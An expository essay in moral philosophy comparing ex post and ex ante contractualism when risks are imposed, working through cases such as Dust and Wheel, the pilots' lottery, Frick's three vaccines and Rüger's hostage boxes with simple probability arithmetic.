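# Ex post contractualism when no particular person is certain to be harmed

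## Contractualism and two ways of judging risk

Contractualism, in the narrow sense, is a theory of what makes actions wrong. T. M. Scanlon set it out most fully in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Its main rival, utilitarianism, holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Scanlon holds that we should act in ways we could justify to every other person individually, and that a large total does not justify an act to someone who is made worse off to achieve it. Ex post contractualism is one way to extend this idea to decisions with uncertain results. It measures the objections to a risky act by the harms people would end up suffering, rather than by the odds they faced beforehand.

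For Scanlon, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that someone could reasonably reject. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) describes two rules that determine most of what "reasonably" means. Under the individualist restriction, people may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, not on behalf of a group or because of how well the world goes overall. Under the greater burden principle, a person must drop an objection if every alternative would burden someone else much more heavily.

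In this literature, a complaint is the reason one person has for rejecting an act or principle because of what it does to that person. The test is to find the strongest complaint anyone has against each option, then choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest. Complaints need not concern well-being. For example, a woman can object to a rule that picks her out by race even if a random rule would reduce her well-being just as much. Complaints also need not come from identifiable people. Scanlon works with "standpoints", meaning the reasons that anyone in a certain position would normally have.

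His best-known illustration, which Steuwer (2021) retells in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, is an accident in a television transmitter room. Jones, who works there, is lying on the floor and suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to help him is to interrupt the signal for about fifteen minutes, while millions of people are watching a World Cup match. Suppose that Jones's pain rates 1,000 on some scale and each viewer's annoyance rates 1. With five million viewers, someone who adds the annoyances together gets 5,000,000 against 1,000 and keeps the broadcast running. A contractualist compares individual complaints instead of adding them, because nobody undergoes the total. No viewer has a complaint larger than 1, so Jones's complaint wins however many viewers there are. Utilitarians overlook what John Rawls called the separateness of persons.

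The ban on adding complaints together has consequences that are hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* discusses a case from an article by John Taurek in which five swimmers are stuck on one rock and a sixth on another, the tide is coming in, and the lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. All six have the same complaint against being left to drown. None of the five can add that four others will drown too, because that is not something that happens to him. The complaints are therefore tied, and tossing a coin seems right. A contractualist can reply that a coin toss treats the extra swimmers as if they were not there, which gives each of them a complaint of his own. But that reply only breaks ties, so it doesn't help with a case suggested by Derek Parfit's work, where one person will suffer agony for a hundred years unless a million people suffer it for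 a hundred years minus a day. The one person has the slightly larger complaint, so the million must suffer instead.

Partial aggregation is an attempt to keep the right answer about Jones without this result. It is the view that many lesser claims can together outweigh a graver one, but only if each is serious enough to be relevant to it. Horton (2021), in *Partial aggregation in ethics*, starts by asking whether there is any number of people you should save from paralysis rather than save one person from death, and whether there is any number you should save from a migraine instead. Many people answer yes to paralysis and no to migraine. A partial aggregationist can get both answers by first comparing each claim with the strongest claim on the other side and discarding those that are too slight, then adding up the rest and satisfying the side with the larger total. Migraines are discarded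 at the first step, so their number makes no difference, while enough cases of paralysis outweigh a death. Risk makes it harder to decide which claims to discard. A one-in-a-million chance of death could count as a claim about death, which is as serious as claims get, or as a claim one millionth as strong, which a partial aggregationist would presumably discard.

### Why risk is a difficulty

Jones will certainly go on suffering unless someone cuts the signal, but real decisions seldom offer that kind of certainty. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried's observation that no conduct, judged in advance, is certain to harm anyone, since even a gun aimed at somebody's head might misfire. The problem for contractualists is that hardly any conduct is certain to be harmless either.

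The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the point with Bob, who lives in a large city and benefits greatly from cars, both his own and other people's. One day, a driver who has done nothing wrong hits and kills him. Bob would have been better off in a city without cars. Everyone else would have found such a city inconvenient, but no single person's inconvenience is as bad as an early death. So it seems that Bob can reject any principle that permits driving. The same reasoning would forbid every useful activity that carries some risk, since in a large population each will almost certainly kill someone eventually.

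The test applies to principles, which matters for how it treats small risks. James (2012) observes in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* that the chance of killing someone on one trip to the store may be too small for the driver to take into account, while the same chance over thousands of trips may well matter to whoever sets the rules. A contractualist could limit the theory to harms that are certain to occur and leave risk to utilitarians, but then the theory would apply to almost nothing. Alternatively, a contractualist could accept the ban on risky activities, but nobody would follow it.

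### Ex ante and ex post complaints

The two main answers differ over what Bob's complaint should reflect. To illustrate, suppose the city has a million residents, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of dying in a faultless accident at some point. Suppose also that, on a common scale of burdens, an early death rates 10,000 and a life without cars rates 100.

*Ex ante contractualism* measures each person's complaint by that person's prospects at the time of the decision. A resident's complaint against driving is the badness of death multiplied by its probability, or 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1. The complaint against banning cars is 100, so driving is permissible. The city can tell every resident, including Bob, that the policy was a good bet for them.

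*Ex post contractualism* measures complaints by the harms people suffer in the possible outcomes, even if nobody knows who will suffer them. Among a million residents, we should expect about a hundred deaths. Each person who dies has an undiscounted complaint of 10,000, and the complaints against a ban are still only 100 each, so driving is wrong on this view.

Despite the label "ex post", Endörfer stresses that the ex post contractualist decides beforehand, by looking at the outcome that one should expect. Steuwer finds the label unhelpful because a theory of risk is supposed to guide people who do not know the outcome, so it is unclear what it could mean for such a theory to be "about outcomes". This puzzle does not matter in the driving example, because every outcome worth considering includes some deaths.

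Scanlon gave the ex post answer in 1998. According to Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019), his reason was that some rules are objectionable even though they look good to everyone in advance. A rule that forces a few people, chosen at random, to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments might advance medicine so much that it improves everybody's prospects. Ex ante, nobody seems to have grounds to reject this rule, but Scanlon thought that the people who end up being experimented on do. He has since changed his position and credits an early version of an article by Johann Frick, the leading defender of the ex ante view. Rüger, Michael Otsuka and others still defend ex post versions of contractualism.

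James describes the choice as a dilemma. Ex post complaints make it hard to justify the risks that most public policy creates, but if contractualists use ex ante complaints instead, it is unclear how their view differs from cost-benefit analysis, in which officials add up everyone's expected gains and losses. He chooses the ex ante version and tries to show that it does differ. I don't think the numbers above help us choose between the two versions, because both verdicts follow directly from the definitions.

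### Certain victims and possible ones

Imagine that a thousand people each swallow one pill. Exactly one pill contains a lethal poison, and a label shows that Ann has it. Because she is certain to die, her prospects and her outcome are the same, so she has a full complaint on either view.

If the label is removed, someone is still certain to die, but it could be any of the thousand people, so each faces a risk of 0.1 per cent. Ex ante, each person's complaint is at most a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death, while ex post, whoever holds the poisoned pill has a complaint of full strength. Sophia Reibetanz defended the ex post view, arguing that not knowing who the victim will be is no reason to discount the victim's complaint.

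Finally, suppose that all the pills come from one batch, and that there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the whole batch is poisoned. Each person's risk is the same as before, so nothing has changed for an ex ante contractualist. But now the most likely result by far is that nobody will die, so the ex post contractualist can no longer point to a person, known or unknown, who will. Endörfer concedes in a footnote that where no harm is foreseeable, even ex post contractualists might discount complaints for improbability, though they disagree about how.

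Whether a real risk resembles the unlabelled pill or the bad batch depends on how people's risks are correlated. Two people might each face a 10 per cent risk of death. Their risks are *independent* if one person's death does not change the probability of the other's. Both then survive with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, so the chance of at least one death is 19 per cent. Their risk is *shared*, or perfectly correlated, if either both die or neither does. The chance of at least one death is then only 10 per cent.

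| | Independent risks | Shared risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody dies | 81% | 90% |
| Exactly one person dies | 18% | 0% |
| Both die | 1% | 10% |
| At least one death | 19% | 10% |
| Expected number of deaths | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The expected number of deaths is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It is 0.2 for both the independent risks (0.18 × 1 + 0.01 × 2) and the shared risk (0.10 × 2). The shared risk is less likely to cause any deaths, but it causes more on average when it does.

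The gap widens quickly as the number of people grows. If ten people face independent risks of 10 per cent, the chance of at least one death is about 65 per cent, and with fifty people it is above 99 per cent. If they share a single risk, the chance stays at 10 per cent however many people there are. Independent risks in a large population are therefore close to the case in which someone unknown is certain to die, while a shared risk belongs with the cases in which possibly nobody will.

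The expected number of victims is easily confused with the chance that there will be at least one. Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable when each of *n* people has a chance of roughly 1/*n* of suffering it, and restates this as a probability near one that at least one person will. A risk of 1/*n* to each of *n* people does give one expected victim. But the chance of at least one victim is about 63 per cent if the risks are independent and *n* is large, and it is 1/*n* if the risk is shared, so that either everyone is harmed or no one is. For a million people, a shared risk gives a chance of one in a million. An ex post contractualist therefore has to decide whether the expected number of victims matters or the chance that there will be one.

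Are complaints against a risk weaker when it is not certain that anyone will be harmed, and should they be? If they are, a government could make a dangerous policy easier to justify by linking people's risks so that either everyone is harmed or no one is, without making anyone safer or lowering the expected number of deaths. If they are not, the ex post contractualist has to explain whose complaint keeps its full strength when everyone will very likely be fine.

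## One certain death among millions of unknown people

The unlabelled pills were an easy case because nobody would lose anything if all thousand were thrown away. Governments can usually protect unknown people only by burdening somebody else, and they may well know who that is. Michael Otsuka devised a series of cases about such choices, which Steuwer retells and extends. In two of them, Dust and Wheel, the choice is between protecting one man's leg and preventing exactly one death among forty million people.

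### Dust

A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the Midwest of the United States, and the government has two ways to contain it. The first will release a hazard over Florida as a side effect, where Bob Johnson will lose a leg because nobody can get him out in time. The second will send a cloud of dust over California and kill exactly one of its forty million residents, the only one with a genetic trait that makes the dust lethal. Nobody knows who has the trait.

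Otsuka and Steuwer both think the government should choose Florida. Their view is hard to accept if we measure complaints by what the government knows about each named resident. If death counts as 10,000, as in the driving example, and the loss of a leg as 1,000, then Bob's complaint is 1,000, because he is certain to lose his leg. Each Californian's complaint is 10,000 × 1/40,000,000, or 0.00025, which is about as serious as a complaint about having to cross the road. Bob's complaint is four million times as strong, so on this measure the dust should go to California.

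Adding up the Californians' complaints would fix this, since forty million times 0.00025 is 10,000. But anyone who adds here has to explain why we may not add up the football fans' annoyance and leave Jones on the transmitter room floor. Otsuka gets to Florida without adding anything:

1. If the government releases the dust, exactly one Californian will die.
2. That Californian is a real person, alive now, with a whole life to lose.
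3. The government doesn't know the victim's name, but its ignorance does not make the loss any smaller.
4. So the victim has a complaint of 10,000 against the dust.
5. Bob's complaint is only 1,000, so the government should choose Florida.

Somebody in California dies, whereas nobody in the transmitter room case experiences the combined annoyance of five million viewers.

Rüger has a case that isolates the third step. A villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. One box is made of ordinary glass, and if he shoots at it, he kills the person inside. The other 25 are made of heavy glass, which stops the bullets but cracks, and if he shoots at them, the debris disfigures the people inside and lowers their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist will tell you to save her. But suppose the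 boxes are opaque, so that neither you nor the hostages know who is where. Each hostage's expected well-being is then about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. An ex ante contractualist who goes by these prospects must let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make that difference, and it is hard to think of a reason.

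Sophia Reibetanz defended the fourth step in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998), but only for cases in which we know that a principle will harm someone. When we do not know this, she discounts each person's complaint by the improbability of the harm, as an ex ante contractualist would. Critics have objected to treating the two kinds of case differently, since even a tiny chance that nobody dies moves a case from the first kind to the second.

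In *Risking Life and Limb*, Otsuka applies one rule to both kinds of case. He weights a complaint by the chance that *someone* suffers the harm, whatever the chance for any particular person. In Dust that chance is 100 per cent, so Otsuka and Reibetanz agree. They would disagree about two people who face independent 10 per cent risks of death. Reibetanz would discount each complaint to 10 per cent of its full strength, while Otsuka would discount it to 19 per cent, the chance that at least one of them dies.

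### Describing the victim

Steuwer accepts the verdict in Dust but denies that we have to look at outcomes to reach it. The Californian with the trait exists before the government decides, and is the same person whatever the government does. So there is already someone whom the dust is certain to kill, and that person can object to it in advance.

This works because people's prospects can vary with how we refer to them, as Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle*. Suppose that the person with the trait is Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara. Under her name, she has a one-in-forty-million risk of death, as far as anyone knows. Under the description "the Californian with the trait", she is certain to die. Mahtani says that unless we restrict which descriptions count, it is not well defined whether an option improves everyone's prospects.

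Steuwer argues that we should consider only descriptions that pick out the same person in every outcome the decision could lead to, which he calls *rigid designators*. Among these, we should prefer descriptions that reveal the *objective* risk someone faces, meaning the chance that exists in the world. An *epistemic* risk reflects only how unsure we are. The government's one-in-forty-million figure for Charlotte Williams is purely epistemic, since her genes already determine whether she will be harmed. On Steuwer's theory, which he calls *objective ex ante contractualism*, complaints belong to particular people who exist at the time of the decision, and we discount each complaint by the objective chance that the harm will not happen.

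Johann Frick, by contrast, thinks it matters whether we can identify the victim. If that is impossible or would cost too much, he would treat Dust as a case of forty million tiny complaints. Steuwer answers by imagining the president apologising on television, either to Charlotte Williams by name or to "the Californian with the genetic predisposition, whoever he or she may be". Either way, she is speaking to exactly one person about that person's situation, and the name makes no difference to whether the policy is justifiable. Contractualists already count complaints that nobody has raised or ever will, so they have no obvious reason to ignore one because the government can't identify the person who has it.

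Thinking of people by name can even hide a conflict between their interests. Steuwer adapts an example of Mahtani's in which a doctor must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease *x* and the other has disease *y*, but the doctor can't tell which. If she thinks of them by name, each is equally likely to have either disease, so their interests seem to coincide. If she thinks of them as "the patient with *x*" and "the patient with *y*", she can see that any treatment would help one at the other's expense. She knows this conflict exists, so she should not reason in a way that hides it.

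### Wheel

Wheel is the same as Dust except for how the victim in California dies. The second option puts every Californian under a giant roulette wheel in the sky, which will spin and drop a ball that kills exactly one person. The wheel is *indeterministic*, meaning that nothing before the spin determines where the ball will land. No hidden trait determines who dies, and each Californian has an objective one-in-forty-million chance of death.

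Otsuka still favors Florida, because the government still knows that one person will die and that the death will be as bad as any other. But in Wheel, unlike in Dust, no particular person is certain to be the victim when the government decides. "The Californian whom the ball will hit" refers to different people in different outcomes, so it is not a rigid designator, and no Californian faces more than a tiny objective risk. On Steuwer's view, the government may therefore choose California in Wheel, although it must choose Florida in Dust.

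Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, offer a principle that supports Otsuka here, though they do not discuss Wheel. In their example, two children, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She can give both of them a safe medicine or both of them a risky one. In the table, 1 stands for full sight, 0.8 for a considerable impairment and 0.65 for a severe one, and the two states of the world are equally likely.

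| | State A | State B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe medicine | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 |
| Risky medicine | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 |

The risky medicine gives each child an expected value of 0.825, against 0.8 for the safe one, so it is the better bet for both. But Teresa cares especially about whoever ends up worse off. If she knew that state A would come about, she would choose the safe medicine rather than leave Bill at 0.65 so that Adam could see perfectly. If she knew that it would be state B, she would choose the safe medicine for Adam's sake. She doesn't know which state it will be, but she knows that she would choose the safe medicine in either case. According to the principle of full information, if you would rightly rank two options the same way in every state of the world that might come about, you should already rank them that way. The principle therefore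 implies that Teresa should choose the safe medicine now.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply to the objection that either child's guardian would have agreed to the risky medicine. They say the guardians would agree only because they are badly informed. If Teresa could easily find out that the risky medicine would leave Bill at 0.65, she could not skip the inquiry and then justify her choice to him by saying that his uninformed guardian had agreed. Even when she cannot find out which child will lose, she knows that a fully informed guardian of one of them would object.

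This applies to Wheel, which has forty million possible states, one for each person the ball might hit. In one of them it hits Charlotte Williams, and a government that knew this would be choosing between her life and Bob's leg. It would choose Florida, and would do the same in the other 39,999,999 states, where someone else's life is at stake. The government therefore knows now what it would choose with full information, and should choose Florida without waiting to learn the name. This argument does not involve adding small risks together.

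The principle gives Teresa no guidance if Adam is the only child. With full information, she would choose the risky medicine in state A and the safe one in state B, so she cannot tell in advance which she would choose. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve point out that the same is true whenever everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated. Suppose that the batch of pills with a 0.1 per cent chance of being poisoned would cure a bad headache. If we knew the batch was poisoned, we would throw it away, and if we knew it was clean, we would hand it out. So the argument that settles Wheel cannot show that people have full complaints against a shared risk.

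### Who has the complaint?

Steuwer replies to the ex post view by returning to the president's speech. In Wheel, the president can only address whichever Californian the ball will turn out to kill. This sounds much like her speech to the person with the genetic trait, but when she gives it, it is not about any particular person. Steuwer says the president is addressing a compound of different people from different possible outcomes. This compound is not one of the separate people to whom contractualists owe a justification.

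If Bob must give up his leg, he can ask for whose sake he is doing it. Nobody will ever be able to tell him, because once the government chooses Florida, the wheel never spins, and there will never be a fact about whom it would have killed.

Otsuka accepts that there may be no fact of the matter about who the victim would have been, but denies that this weakens the case for preventing the greater harm. The full-information argument can also work without such a fact, because the government only has to compare Bob's loss with each possible result of the spin. Every result includes a death, which is worse than the loss of a leg, so the California outcome is worse wherever the ball lands.

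Steuwer doesn't dispute that Florida leads to the better outcome, but he thinks the government may choose California anyway, just as many people think it can be wrong to violate someone's rights even when doing so would produce the best results. He also explains how to justify the choice to the person the ball hits. Before the spin, her risk was so small that she would not have been allowed to avoid it by letting Bob lose his leg. If Bob had needed an ambulance to save his leg, she would have had to call one, even if there was a tiny chance that it would skid and kill her. Since she would not have been allowed to put her own safety ahead of Bob's leg, she cannot complain that a stranger didn't do so for her.

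The comparison with the ambulance is weaker than it looks because it leaves out what an ex post contractualist thinks is the most important fact about the case. A government that spins the wheel knows that it will kill somebody, while someone who calls an ambulance will almost certainly kill nobody.

The number of deaths also poses a problem for Steuwer's view. If the wheel drops ten balls and kills ten people, each Californian's risk is only one in four million, so he still permits the government to save Bob's leg. He grants that many people find this hard to accept. He answers that we can override contractualism when enough unknown people would die, just as most people who believe in rights think we may override them to prevent a catastrophe. He doesn't say how many deaths it would take.

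### Doomed and luckless victims

Dust and Wheel call for different answers only if it matters whether the victim's fate is settled before the government acts. Steuwer thinks it does. He calls the victim in Dust *doomed*, because she has no chance of survival once the government releases the dust, and the victim in Wheel *luckless*, because she had an excellent chance and lost. He builds on John Broome's remark that people who lose a lottery for a scarce good have some grounds for complaint, but stronger grounds if they could never have won. Steuwer thinks the same is true of lotteries for burdens, such as the Vietnam War draft lottery.

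An ex post contractualist could accept some of this. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve show that their principle is compatible with it, as long as we describe outcomes fully. Bill's outcome might then be "severely impaired, but had an even chance of full sight", which could be less unfair than the same impairment without the chance. They do not take a position on whether it is. In Wheel, however, the chance would have to count for a great deal, enough to make up for the difference between a Californian's death and the loss of Bob's leg, even though the person the ball hits dies just as the victim in Dust does.

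Rüger doubts that objective chances exist at the physical level, and thinks a moral theory becomes less attractive if it depends on them. If physics settles everything in advance, the wheel's victim was always certain to die too. Steuwer answers that chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. The exact force of a flick may determine how a coin lands, but no one can choose to flick with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons. People can only choose to toss the coin, and at the level of people and coins the result is open. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the odds are still fifty-fifty, but only because we don't know the result.

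That answer makes the timing of the spin very important. Suppose the wheel spun last night in a sealed room, and this afternoon it will drop the ball on the person it selected unless the government chooses Florida. A particular person is now certain to die without that choice, so on Steuwer's view she has a full complaint and the government must choose Florida. If the government had decided yesterday, before the spin, it would have been permitted to choose California. Nobody has learned anything in between, and the same number of people will die. Steuwer can accept this result, but it is difficult to see what the Californians gain if the spin comes after the decision.

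### The pilots

Steuwer's best evidence that people care about dooming is a story from the Second World War, which Anatol Rapoport told as a real event but could not vouch for. Pilots at an Allied air base in the South Pacific had only a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Someone proposed that half of them, chosen by lot, should fly with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, while the other half would not have to fly. The base turned the plan down, even though it would have cut the risk of death from 75 per cent to 50 per cent.

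In Steuwer's own version, all the pilots take off and nobody knows which planes carry the bombs. Pilots who find out at the first target that their planes are empty fly on to another base. Each pilot's epistemic risk is 50 per cent, so an ex ante contractualist who uses epistemic risks may approve. Steuwer says an ex post contractualist would approve because fewer pilots are likely to die. But this follows only if she uses numbers to break ties, since a victim is practically certain under either plan and the strongest single complaint is the same. Steuwer thinks the plan is as objectionable as the original and that only his own view explains why. On his view, the problem is that the plan dooms half the pilots, while ordinary missions doom nobody.

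A random draw complicates this because, before it takes place, each pilot has an objective 50 per cent chance of death under the plan, which is better than 75. Steuwer responds with Frick's *Decomposition Test*, which requires every step of a policy to be justifiable to each person at the time of that step. By the time the planes leave, the draw is over and half the pilots are certain to die. Nir Eyal has suggested that people instead object to the plan because the commanders would be killing their own men. Steuwer says his reaction would not change if saboteurs had drained the fuel and the commanders merely failed to call the planes back.

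Even so, the case supports his view only if we measure complaints in a particular way. We can compare the chance of survival that each of a hundred pilots has just after the draw.

| | One-way plan | Ordinary missions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 50 pilots with bombs | 0% | 25% |
| The 50 pilots with empty planes | 100% | 25% |
| Expected deaths | 50 | 75 |

A complaint usually depends on what someone loses compared with the alternative. Under the one-way plan, each pilot with bombs loses a 25 per cent chance of survival. Under ordinary missions, each pilot who would have had an empty plane loses a 75 per cent chance, so these pilots have the stronger complaint, and there are just as many of them. If we looked only at how likely each pilot is to die, the strongest complaint would be against the one-way plan, because 100 per cent is worse than 75.

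Steuwer himself measures complaints by what people lose when he discusses a rescue case from Caspar Hare. You can go north and save one person for certain, or go south, where an indeterministic coin will decide which of two people you save. Steuwer says that if you go north, each of the two people in the south can complain that you deprived them of a 50 per cent chance to live. He thinks we may add these two complaints together because they are close enough in strength to the northern person's complaint against certain death. He thinks the unfairness of giving the two no chance at all then decides the case in favour of going south.

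The same reasoning favours the one-way plan over ordinary missions, unless the doomed pilots' complaint of unfairness outweighs twenty-five extra deaths per hundred pilots.

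## A vaccine in everyone's interest that will kill a few

In Dust and Wheel, Bob's interests and the Californians' interests conflict from the start. Public health officials often face a different kind of choice, in which one option is the best bet for every person but will still kill some of them. Ex post contractualism seems to rule that option out. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) describes how the ex post view handles such choices in order to reject the view.

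### Three vaccines

A virus will kill a million young children unless we vaccinate them, and we can produce only one vaccine. Rüger sets out Frick's options side by side.

| | What happens to the children | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine 1 | All survive, each with one permanently paralysed leg | 0 |
| Vaccine 2 | Each has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and an independent 0.1% chance that the vaccine fails and the virus kills them | 1,000 |
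| Vaccine 3 | 999,000 survive unharmed, but the vaccine is certain to fail for 1,000 children whom we can already identify by their genes | 1,000 |

Frick compares Vaccine 1 with each of the others. He calls the children who die under Vaccine 2 luckless and those who die under Vaccine 3 doomed. Steuwer uses the same words, but for him a victim can be doomed without anyone knowing who she is.

Vaccine 3 involves no uncertainty, so all contractualists should agree about it. On Rüger's scale, full health is 10, death is 0 and life with one paralysed leg is 8. Each doomed child loses 8 if we choose Vaccine 3 over Vaccine 1, and each of the other children loses 2 if we choose Vaccine 1. The doomed children have the stronger complaints, so we should choose Vaccine 1, even though 999,000 children will each lose the use of a leg to save the other thousand.

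Contractualists disagree about Vaccine 2. It gives each child an expected value of 9.99, against 8 for Vaccine 1, so an ex ante contractualist chooses it. But the chance that it fails nobody is 0.999 to the power of a million, or about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. An ex post contractualist therefore expects someone to die with a complaint of 8, and chooses Vaccine 1 again. She would probably be indifferent between Vaccines 2 and 3. Frick objects that she has confused "we know that someone will die" with "there is someone whom we know will die".

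*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) discusses a case closer to an ordinary vaccination programme. We can vaccinate a hundred million children against a disease that is serious but not fatal. The vaccine gives each child an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. We should expect about a hundred deaths, and the chance of none is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

The disease is bad for every child who catches it, but not as bad as dying. On the ex post view, the children whom the vaccine kills have the strongest complaints, so it seems that we must leave a hundred million children exposed to the disease. These children also have a grievance that the unlucky children in Frick's case lack, because this vaccine kills children who would otherwise have lived, while Vaccine 2 merely fails to save some children from the virus. Even so, most people would approve of this vaccine.

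### Air travel

Ashford (2003) argues in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism* that the problem extends well beyond medicine. She claims that, as things stand, contractualists have to do about as much for people in need as utilitarians do, even though many philosophers turn to contractualism because utilitarianism seems too demanding. She adds that utilitarianism would be much less demanding if the world were in a better state, whereas contractualism would remain exceedingly demanding in any state of the world we could realistically bring about.

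Her example of air travel helps explain why. Parts occasionally fall from aircraft and injure people on the ground. In one version that Endörfer discusses, ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a severe injury over a lifetime. If the risks are independent, we should expect ten injuries, and the chance that nobody is injured is about one in 22,000. No passenger would lose as much from a ban on flying as someone who loses an arm to falling debris, so an ex post contractualist has to support the ban. Ending poverty would not change this, because people in a rich and just society would still want to fly and debris would still fall.

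Scanlon tried to avoid this result by saying that people may run such risks if they take reasonable precautions. But the ten injuries could be the ones that happen even after airlines take every reasonable precaution. To call a precaution sufficient, we have to say that the benefits of flying justify the injuries it fails to prevent, and an ex post contractualist has trouble saying that.

Compensation might make flying easier to justify. Endörfer argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why we owe someone who loses an arm compensation for the whole injury, because that view discounts the injury by its improbability. He thinks the ex post view can explain this, and that even where compensation is impossible, the ex post view is less restrictive than its critics suppose. But it is hard to see how compensation could answer the complaint of a child killed by a vaccine.

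### One child at a time

Frick's main argument for Vaccine 2 begins with a single child, whom Suikkanen calls Clara. She will die of the virus unless she takes Vaccine 1, which will paralyse one of her legs, or Vaccine 2, which carries a 0.1 per cent risk of death. If we care only about Clara, we should give her Vaccine 2. If she is unlucky, she will have no grounds for complaint, because we did what was best for her given what we knew.

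If a second child is in the same position as Clara, the vaccine each child gets does not affect the other's chances. Neither would gain anything if the other took Vaccine 1, so their interests do not conflict. The same is true when we add a third child, and so on up to a million. We can then tell each child that we chose what was in their own best interest. If giving Vaccine 2 to a million children is wrong, it must have become wrong at some point as we added children, although no addition made anyone's prospects worse.

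This could happen under Otsuka's rule, which weights the complaint against a death by the chance that somebody dies. On Rüger's scale, a death under Vaccine 2 is a loss of 8 compared with Vaccine 1, while each paralysed leg is a loss of 2. The complaint against Vaccine 2 is therefore stronger once the chance of at least one death passes 25 per cent. With 287 children, the chance is just under 25 per cent and we should choose Vaccine 2. Adding one more child takes it just over, so we should switch to Vaccine 1, and it would be hard to explain that switch to the parents of the first 287.

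Frick thinks the ex post view gets this result by covertly adding complaints together. Suppose that Stephen is one of the children who die under Vaccine 2. If Clara would have no complaint on her own, why should Stephen have one as part of a large group? The answer seems to be that if he had lived, some other child would probably have died. But another child's death does not happen to Stephen, and a contractualist may consider only what happens to him. Frick says that this answer combines complaints from different possible worlds. Since the risks are independent, nobody would have died in Stephen's place, and the other deaths were just as likely whether he lived or not. This makes it even harder to see why those deaths should strengthen his complaint.

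The argument also works if every dose shares the same defect. But it does not justify every rule that people would welcome in advance. Scanlon's rule allowing forced medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects, but it fails Frick's Decomposition Test because at some stage researchers have to experiment on a particular person against their will. Vaccination passes because each injection improves the prospects of the child who receives it.

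The argument also permits far more than a thousand deaths. If life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, Clara does better with Vaccine 2 as long as its risk of death is below 20 per cent. A 19 per cent risk to each of a million children would kill about 190,000 of them, and an ex ante contractualist would still have to prefer it to a vaccine that saved them all. Even if a paralysed leg is less bad than that, and life with one is worth 9.5, the argument permits any risk below 5 per cent, which could mean almost 50,000 deaths.

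### Agreeing without knowing

Francis finds the argument from each child's prospects "persuasive, but not decisive". Before the vaccinations, it looks as if every child should have one, but afterwards we will see that the vaccine was not in the interests of the children it killed. We could have predicted this, and these children's actual interests might matter more than what seemed to be in their interests before we knew who would die. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve made a similar point about Adam's and Bill's guardians.

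This weakens the claim that the parents' agreement settles the matter. But Clara's parents are ignorant too, and if she dies, Vaccine 2 will turn out not to have been in her interest either. Hardly anyone would conclude that they should have let the virus paralyse her leg. Ignorance alone therefore cannot explain why Vaccine 2 would be right for one child and wrong for a million. The relevant difference is that the doctors can be practically certain of a death only in the larger group. An ex post contractualist still has to explain why this knowledge gives any particular child a stronger complaint, and Frick denies that it does.

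On Steuwer's view, it also matters why the parents don't know whether Vaccine 2 will work for Stephen. If his genes already determine that it won't, he is certain to die if we choose it, and his parents agree only because they don't know this. If the vaccine's failure is a matter of chance, there is no such fact for them to know. Frick means his probabilities to be epistemic and thinks the difference doesn't matter morally, so he would approve of Vaccine 2 in both cases.

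Ex post contractualists could also appeal to the parents' agreement. Francis mentions Alec Walen's suggestion that people who stand to gain from a package of benefits and risks would withdraw their claims against the risks. An ex post contractualist could then approve of the vaccine without discounting anyone's complaint. This would not help with air travel, because people under the flight path who never fly have no reason to withdraw their claims.

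### Has Frick let aggregation back in?

Rüger finds the single-person argument "very seductive", but thinks contractualists should reject it. In his variant of Vaccine 3, doctors have tested all the children and found exactly a thousand for whom the vaccine will fail, but a computer fault has destroyed the record of which children they are. Each child now has an epistemic risk of 0.1 per cent, just as with Vaccine 2, so Frick must prefer this vaccine to Vaccine 1. If a technician recovers the record, Frick must switch to Vaccine 1, although the other vaccine would still fail for the same children.

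Frick accepts something close to this when a test to identify the doomed children would be very expensive. We can tell each child that, given reasonable limits on what we can spend to learn more, the vaccine is very likely to help. Rüger replies with a case in which a second vaccine would also fail for a thousand unknown children, but probably for different ones. We have no reason to prefer either vaccine, so we choose one at random. If we then learn the names of the children it will fail, we should not switch to the other, because that would arbitrarily favour one group of victims over another. So learning the names does not seem to be a reason to change our minds.

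He also accuses Frick of aggregation. In the case of the hostages in opaque boxes, an ex ante contractualist lets the villain kill one person to spare 25 others, in heavy-glass boxes, from disfigurement. Each disfigurement counts as a loss of 0.5 and a death as a loss of 10. With fewer than twenty heavy-glass boxes, each hostage has better prospects if the villain shoots at those boxes. With exactly twenty the prospects are equal, and with more than twenty each hostage has better prospects if he kills the person in the ordinary box. Twenty is also the number at which the disfigurements add up to one death, so the ex ante contractualist switches at exactly the same point as a utilitarian, although adding hostages does not make anyone's disfigurement worse.

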